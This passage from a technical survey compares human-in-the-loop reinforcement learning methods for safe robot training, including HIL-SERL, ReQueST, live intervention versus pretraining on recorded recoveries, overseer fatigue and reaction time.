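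### Robots that learn from live corrections

Reinforcement learning can improve on the person's corrections as well as copy them. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) presents HIL-SERL, which adds live corrections to SERL. SERL is the system without a fallback in Shithil and Liu's comparisons.

Training begins with 20 to 30 demonstrations. The robot then practises while a person holds a 3D mouse, ready to take over if the robot gets stuck or heads for a state it cannot get out of. The person intervenes often at first and less as the policy improves. Each correction goes into both the demonstration buffer and the buffer of the robot's own experience, and every training batch draws half its data from each. The buffers contain the person's action, which gives the policy an example of a better action that Thananjeyan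 and colleagues' relabelling doesn't provide.

The table compares HIL-SERL with policies cloned from the same amount of human data.

| Task | Training time | Success, cloning | Success, HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mounting a solid-state drive | 1 hour | 79% | 100% |
| Inserting a memory card | 1.5 hours | 29% | 100% |
| Grasping and inserting a USB plug | 2.5 hours | 26% | 100% |
| Fitting a timing belt with two arms | 6 hours | 2% | 100% |

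These impressive results measure how well the robot learned the task, not how many accidents the person prevented. A low-level controller designed to keep contact safe while the policy explored also provided part of the protection.

Human help can also distort what the policy learns. Suppose the robot drives a connector into the motherboard, and a person backs the robot off and plugs the connector in. The attempt counts as a success, so the bad movement may get some of the credit. Luo and colleagues advise against frequent long interventions that complete the task, because they inflate the value estimates and can make training unstable. *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) criticises existing methods for treating all steps of a human-assisted attempt alike. One response is to give the policy a negative reward whenever an intervention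 begins, similar to the penalty for using a recovery policy.

More recent systems try to reduce the person's work. *UniIntervene* (2026) adds automated interventions to HIL-SERL. Across five tasks on a real robot arm, average success rose from 81% to 88%, and the human intervention rate fell from 34.3% to 14.6%. But fewer interventions do not always mean better learning. FA-RL, another method in the same comparison, lowered the intervention rate to 24.6%, but average success fell to 77%. The intervention rate can also drop because the person has stopped paying attention, so *ReF-HIL* (2026) separately tests the final policies with no human help.

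In *UniIntervene++* (2026), a learned agent chooses when to take over, what correction to make and when to return control, while a person remains as a safety backstop. This agent does much the same job as a recovery policy and its handover rule, but it learns online alongside the task policy.

### Judging accidents that never happened

People can also teach an agent about danger by judging imagined behaviour. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (2019) introduced this method, called ReQueST, in simple two-dimensional tasks with automated feedback. *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) tested it with data from people. The agent had to collect three apples in a simulated 3D world without falling off the edge.

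1. People explore the world and try to avoid the edge. A network learns from the recordings to predict what the agent will see after each action.
2. This network generates short videos of imagined behaviour, including falls.
3. A person draws a curve for each video to show how good or bad each moment is, from 1 to −1.
4. A second network learns to predict these scores. The program then searches for imagined behaviour that this network rates especially high or low, and the person scores those videos too, which exposes the network's mistakes.
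5. The agent enters the world and plans its actions with both networks.

The exploration took 160 person-hours and the scoring took 10. The ReQueST agent learned with 3 to 20 times fewer falls than a standard reinforcement learning agent, which fell more than 900 times even in the best case. All the falls during ReQueST's training happened because the people exploring made mistakes. But the ReQueST agent collected two of the three apples on average, while the standard agent collected all three.

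When the researchers discarded every recording with a fall and repeated the process, the agent was about as safe as before. Recordings without falls would be useless for training a safety critic, but ReQueST gets its examples of danger from the prediction network, and a person recognises them. This works only if the network can predict what an accident looks like, which is easier for an agent that walks off an edge than for a gripper that pushes a carton.

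Rahtz and colleagues add that some tasks have no near-accidents to learn from. For example, a robot holding a porcelain cup above a stone floor is safe until it lets go. They suggest collecting data with plastic cups instead, which is similar to staging mild accidents.

### Live intervention compared with pretraining

A live supervisor has to notice trouble whenever it comes, while a person who stages an accident knows in advance what will go wrong. The trouble isn't always dangerous. *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists three situations in which HIL-SERL needs a person: the arm oscillates around one spot, the policy keeps moving away from the target because its value estimates are wrong, or the arm is about to hit an obstacle or get stuck. But a live supervisor can also react to dangers that nobody thought to stage, such as a child reaching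 into the fridge.

The supervisor also has to react in time. In the earlier braking example, an automatic check had to step in 4 centimetres from the carton. A person who needs 0.8 seconds to react, the average in the Pong experiment, would have to start reacting 18 centimetres away, and would therefore interrupt many harmless approaches. Live intervention is too slow for a walking robot such as the Go1, whose average recovery takes 0.2 seconds and would be over before the person moved. Kelly and colleagues say that HG-DAgger is unsuitable where an expert cannot quickly recognise and respond to danger. Luo and colleagues left out live corrections in a task where the robot flicks a block out of a Jenga tower with a fast-moving whip. A person who records recoveries for pretraining is under less time pressure, because they can start from a stationary leaning carton and repeat the attempt.

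Live intervention has a clear advantage in coverage because people correct the learner in the states it reaches, whether or not anyone foresaw them. But this advantage lasts only while someone keeps watching. The Road Runner agent, for example, got past the Blocker long after the human phase had ended. DAgger's theoretical error bounds don't remove the problem because, as the survey *Physical AI* (2026) notes, they don't guarantee good performance from a finite amount of data.

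Whether live supervision takes more of a person's time than recording recoveries depends on how many times the robot trains. One HIL-SERL run takes an hour or two for most tasks, which is no more than the two to five hours that 200 recorded recoveries would probably take, but a person has to supervise every new run. Watching Shithil and Liu's USB sessions would have taken a person nine hours per method. Even when interventions are rare, the person may still have to watch the whole session. If UniIntervene's intervention rate of 14.6% is a share of training time, the person acts for about 18 minutes of a two-hour session but has to watch the other 102, unless the system can be trusted to call for help.

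Overseers also make mistakes over long periods of watching. In the Pong experiment, an overseer who caught 99% of dangerous actions would have had only a 30% chance of catching all 120 attempted catastrophes. To have a 95% chance, the overseer would have to catch 99.96% of dangerous actions.

There is little direct evidence on fatigue, but there are signs that it matters. Rahtz and colleagues describe their contractors' work as extremely monotonous and recommend frequent breaks, and some contractors reported mild motion sickness. *GAINS* (2026) observes that real interventions are often delayed, inconsistent or noisy, while many algorithms assume that they are reliable. People who collect pretraining data get tired too, but someone can find and correct a wrong label before the robot uses it, whereas a live supervisor who looks away at the wrong moment cannot stop the robot from dropping the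 carton.

### Combining the two

Pretraining and live supervision can compensate for each other's weaknesses. *Trial without Error* proposes starting from a policy cloned from demonstrations, so that the agent makes fewer dangerous attempts while a person watches. The drawback, by the formula above, is that the overseer then waits longer for each example the Blocker needs.

*Res-HIL* (2026) keeps a cloned policy fixed and uses live interventions to train a second network that only adjusts the policy's actions. *Efficiently Combining Human Demonstrations and Interventions for Safe Training of Autonomous Systems* (2018) describes a method by Hilleli and El-Yaniv that is closer to the two-policy arrangement. People train a classifier to recognise unsafe states, and the classifier hands control to a safe policy already learned from demonstrations. This lets the system respond at machine speed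 while still relying on human judgement about when to take over.

Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest the reverse of this, with the safety critic alerting a person in tasks where a recovery policy is hard to learn. They did not test the idea, and a person would need earlier warnings than a recovery policy does. If each step took 0.1 seconds, the five steps of warning in Navigation 1 would give the person only half a second. Giving them 0.8 seconds would require a threshold below about 0.17, which would also cause more alerts about harmless movements.

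A robot that can stop safely does not need such early warnings. The gripper, for example, could stop next to the carton and wait. Saunders and colleagues propose a similar approach for environments that allow it, in which the program blocks any action that might lead somewhere unfamiliar and sends it to a person to judge later. One person could then help several robots, and a budget like ThriftyDAgger's could limit the number of requests.

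None of this helps if the critic fails to detect the danger, as happened before every violation on the surgical robot. A person watching the robot might have prevented some of those violations.
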